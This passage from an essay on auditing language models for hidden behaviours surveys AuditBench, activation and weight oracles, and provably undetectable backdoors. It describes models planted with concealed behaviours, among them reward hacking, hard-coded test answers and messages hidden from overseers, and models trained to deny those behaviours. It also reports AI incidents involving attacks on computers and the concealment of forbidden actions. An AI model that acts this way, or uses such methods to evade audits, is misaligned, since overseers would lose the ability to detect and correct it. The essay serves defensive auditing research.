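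- Seven depend on the topic or task. The model favours Russia's interests, argues against AI regulation, withholds information that could lead to harm to animals, defends the dignity of objects, invents citations about AI safety, hard-codes answers to programming tests, or writes reward functions with loopholes.
- Two depend on the model's situation. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is producing training data.

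The team taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method, in which the model imitates answers that reveal nothing, or a stronger one that also penalizes confessions. This makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always set the model's system prompt and chat with it, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

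| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. These tools helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for them, which Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolding. Without scaffolding, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

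The five white-box tools in AuditBench's comparison, which use a model's internals, all work with activations: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders (which extract features), the logit lens (which translates intermediate states into tokens) and activation oracles. No tool analysed the weights alone, although the base model is public and an auditor could have subtracted its weights from those of the audited model. AuditBench therefore doesn't show whether static analysis would have done better or worse.

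The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

One model opposes AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion, so it didn't need access to the model's internals to find the behaviour.

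No white-box tool helped the agent with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. When the agent could have the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on conversations. The model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the model treats people from different companies. This is the study's most encouraging result for auditing unseen behaviours, because running the model produced a triggering condition that nobody had given the agent.

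An auditor can also fail to use the evidence it has. On the model that hard-codes answers to tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. An auditor given a list of suspicious neurons or tokens from the weights will probably face the same problem.

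A low success rate may mean that the models rarely show their planted behaviours, rather than that the tools failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested the smaller Qwen 3 14B versions of 13 AuditBench models, using prompts meant to trigger each behaviour. Only seven showed the behaviour on more than half of these prompts and clearly more often than the original model. The benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model, since all 56 models have a planted behaviour.

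### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles deserve a closer look, because they can recover information that a model never puts into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt, copies an activation vector v, and adds it to the oracle's residual stream h at a placeholder token:

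h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The scaling gives v the same length as h. The auditor then asks the oracle a question in plain English, such as which word the model is hiding. The oracle trains on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts and about the text before or after an activation. All the training activations come from the original model, but the oracle also works on fine-tuned versions.

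One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a Llama model that secretly follows encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

The secret words were not in the prompts, so the oracle must have used knowledge from the suspect's weights. But it could do so only because that knowledge affected the activations on those prompts, which were designed to elicit the secret. In the two-unit network, unit 1 has an activation of zero on every ordinary input, so no question about those activations could reveal it. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when its confidence is low.

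A related method adds an adapter to the audited model that makes it describe its learned behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained known behaviours into many copies of a base model, then trained a single adapter that makes all the copies report what they learned. On AuditBench models, the adapter outperformed previous methods at identifying behaviours that a model actively hides. Training the adapter requires many labelled fine-tunes of the audited model's base model. The resulting description remains a hypothesis until the auditor finds an input that produces the described behaviour.

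### Without a trusted reference model

The most successful attempts to read triggers from weights depended on comparing the suspect model with clean ones. If the suspect is itself a base model, or was built from an untrusted one, there may be no suitable model to subtract. Kabra and colleagues tried to avoid the need for one by training a language model, which they call a Weight Oracle, to answer questions about the raw weights of other networks.

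The oracle is a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters. It receives each row of a weight matrix as a vector, with a label for the matrix it came from. During training it read about 4,400 tiny transformers, some with harmless defects such as one token having too much influence. None had a backdoor. To examine a new network, the researchers ask 13 questions about unusual weights and combine the answers into a score. The table compares its AUC (0.5 for guessing) with that of the simple statistic based on value and output matrices:

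| Type of backdoor | Simple statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Runs through the value and output matrices | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, but trained to evade weight statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Mostly bypasses those matrices | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Deliberately weak | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The oracle does slightly worse than the statistic on the backdoor best suited to the statistic, about as well on the one trained to evade weight statistics, and much better on the other two. An auditor who doesn't know the type of attack would therefore prefer the oracle.

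False alarms are still a serious problem. In a test with only the first type of backdoor, the setting that caught 94% of the backdoored networks also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 networks had such a backdoor, the oracle would flag about 9 of them and 198 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. An alarm this unreliable could justify further tests, but not rejecting a model. The score also doesn't identify the trigger or the behaviour.

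The method still needs a reference, though not a clean copy of the suspect network. Its oracle learned what is normal from thousands of networks with the same tiny architecture. Nobody could train thousands of large language models for this, and even one would have too many weights for the oracle to process.

### Weights as plain text

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks as text without special training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tested whether this ability is useful for audits. They gave Astra and the smaller open model Qwen3.8-27B text files containing the weights of either two 190-million-parameter language models or two adapters for a larger model. The task was to pick the one bad model or adapter in each pair. The auditing models could read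 and write files but not run code.

| What made one of the pair bad | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Poisoned examples in extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter for a persona that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two effort settings | No better than chance |

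The first two Qwen figures leave out runs that hit a length limit. Guessing would be right half the time, so it would get 7 or more answers out of 10 correct in about 17% of such experiments. It would get 23 or more out of 32 correct in about 1%, if the runs are independent. But those 32 runs used only four adapters, so even this result may not extend to other adapters.

No run identified the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. In its ten correct answers about the model poisoned throughout training, Astra concluded that a few rare special tokens were the trigger, because their embeddings looked trained in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. The real trigger was a keyword that made the model produce gibberish. The gibberish came from the whole vocabulary, including the special tokens, so Astra had probably found traces of the backdoor's output rather than its trigger. An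 auditor would have had no reason to expect these tokens to activate the backdoor when used as inputs.

The task was also easier than a real audit, because Astra knew that exactly one of the two models was poisoned and could compare them. The clean model and the one poisoned throughout came from separate training runs, so they differed in many ways. The model poisoned at the end was the clean model with a little extra training, and chance could explain Astra's results on that pair.

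Tests on small game-playing networks suggest that weights can help an auditor choose inputs to test, even when they don't show what the network does with those inputs. An input that is never active during training gets no gradient and keeps its small starting weights, so the first layer's weights show which inputs were active. One network had learned a version of Whac-A-Mole that used only six of the nine holes. Astra located exactly those six, but never worked out that the player hits a mole by standing still.

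A model that reads weights may also rely on memory to interpret them. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. Claude recognized networks trained on the well-known CIFAR-10 dataset and correctly separated the outputs for vehicles from those for animals. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, Claude still found the two groups but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, because it assumed the dataset's usual order. It also described an accurate classifier of satellite images as one for CIFAR-10's animal photos. Relying on memory is a particular problem when searching for hidden behaviours, which may not resemble anything familiar.

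### Clearing a healthy network

Few experiments test whether an auditor can recognize a model with nothing wrong. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, included such models among networks that decide whether a radiotherapy planning request needs a physicist's attention. The main networks have 433 parameters and are meant to follow four written rules. Some had learned to ignore a rule or apply a wrong threshold. Others had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of tumour-target volumes in which they wrongly approved requests. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but no tools. In a separate test, it could not see the weights but could try up to 150 requests of its own on a network.

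| Network | Reading weights | Testing up to 150 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored rule or wrong threshold | Found 15 of 15 | Found 5 of 5 |
| Hidden trigger | Found 1 of 3 | Found 1 of 3 |
| Healthy | Cleared 2 of 5 without being forced to answer | Cleared 1 of 1 |

The two approaches found different triggers, though the success from testing held up only under a lenient criterion. Simple weight statistics, each chosen with the type of flaw in mind, also found all 15 of the ignored rules and wrong thresholds, but none of the triggers. The healthy networks were the hardest to audit. Of the three it did not clear freely, Opus tentatively cleared one under time pressure, gave no verdict on another, and wrongly reported a flaw in the third. The proposed repair for that nonexistent flaw made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

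Comparing each network's decisions with the written rules on about 400,000 requests separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Checking all 21 networks in the main comparison took 0.4 seconds. The check worked even on requests outside the trigger's range, where the networks with triggers made 354 to 473 errors and the healthy ones made at most three. Training had evidently failed to confine the flaw to its intended range.

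That success depended on having only eight inputs and a program that gives the right answer to every request. For networks this small, formal verification can also prove that no input breaks a rule. An auditor of a language model has neither a complete specification nor a manageable set of inputs.

An auditor may not need access to weights to find ordinary flaws. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model completed a routine audit of small clinical networks without seeing their weights, using a calculator and queries to the networks. But it reported noise and accidents of training as accurately as the planted flaws. An accurate finding can therefore be irrelevant, however the auditor obtains it.

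### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can detect

Some backdoors would remain undetectable even with better methods. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this both for examiners who can only run the model and for examiners who have all its weights.

An attacker can use digital signatures, the cryptographic method that proves who wrote a message, to hide a behaviour from an examiner who can only run the model. The attacker adds a small circuit that changes the classifier's output when the input contains a valid signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so without the key, no efficient search can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

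Someone who reads the weights might notice the circuit that checks signatures and so learn that the backdoor exists. But they could not forge a signature, so they would still have no test input that triggers it.

The result for an examiner with all the weights is stronger. It uses networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The attacker chooses these numbers so that they look random but contain a secret direction, and a small change to the input along that direction flips the output. Even with the weights and the training data, no efficient test can tell such a network from an honest one. The proof depends on several assumptions:

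- The network uses random Fourier features, a method with fixed random first-layer functions, or a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. It is not a transformer with all its layers trained.
- The attacker controls the random numbers used in training.
- The examiner's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network.
- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For random Fourier features these are problems about lattices, and for the ReLU networks the problem is detecting a hidden sparse pattern in random data.

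*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that covers a class of neural networks and language models, but under much stronger cryptographic assumptions.

Backdoors can also come from ordinary training on poisoned examples, which isn't designed to make the altered weights indistinguishable from clean ones and often leaves traces. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably fail their definition of undetectability, because earlier researchers had found such traces in spectra. The proof is therefore no reason to abandon scans like Khilar's, though it doesn't guarantee that they will work.

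How much the proof matters to an auditor depends on who trained the model. A developer worried about poisoned documents in its own training data faces an attacker with limited control over training. A customer who receives a finished model from an untrusted supplier can't rule out a construction designed to defeat inspection, so a weight scan that finds nothing can't certify the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead. The customer supplies the random numbers, and the supplier proves that it ran the agreed procedure. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and they don't solve the problem if the customer relies on the supplier to choose the procedure.

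### What Anthropic's team now works on

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a complete account of how networks work. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards monitoring activations for misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words, and towards finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explained.

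Lindsey argues for monitoring on the grounds that newer models do more of their reasoning internally, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The case for investigations comes from incidents in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing internally when it acted, and activations are the natural evidence for that.

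Both kinds of work start from an input the model has received, so neither can show what an untried trigger would do. Lindsey's reasons are about urgent needs and are not evidence that weight analysis fails.

### An order of work

An auditor needs more than one method to answer all four questions, so the order of the methods matters. It makes sense to start with the weights, because scanning them usually takes little compute and covers components that ordinary inputs never activate. The auditor should compare the suspect model with a trusted base model and several clean fine-tunes, if they exist, and use more than one statistic, since an attack that evades one may show up in another. Running the same scan on known clean models shows how many false alarms to expect. The scan of the suspect model produces a list of tokens, neurons or directions to investigate.

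The auditor can then turn that list into inputs by placing a suspicious token in different kinds of prompt, or by writing text to match the description of a neuron that changed. The AuditBench results are a good reason to also test many generated prompts and have the model write users' messages. Variations on each candidate are worth testing too, because Lelle's backdoors often responded to phrases similar to the trigger. The auditor should still run these searches if the scan finds nothing, since unremarkable weights are weak evidence of safety.

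When an input produces the suspected behaviour, the auditor can test whether the supposed trigger causes it. Removing the trigger from the prompt should stop the behaviour, and adding it to other prompts should produce it. Ablating or patching the suspected components can then show which ones matter. Because other components can compensate for an ablated one (self-repair), the auditor also needs to test components in groups, with matched random groups and ordinary tasks as controls.

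Finally, the auditor should report what remains untested. The report should include the range of inputs and how many the auditor tried, which kinds of trigger the scan would miss, whether an untrusted party controlled the training, and which suspicious components no test activated. For the two-unit network, the auditor could accurately report that unit 1 has an output weight of 5 and a threshold of 10, that x₁ did not exceed 1 in any test, and that the auditor doesn't know whether a user could raise x₁ above 10.
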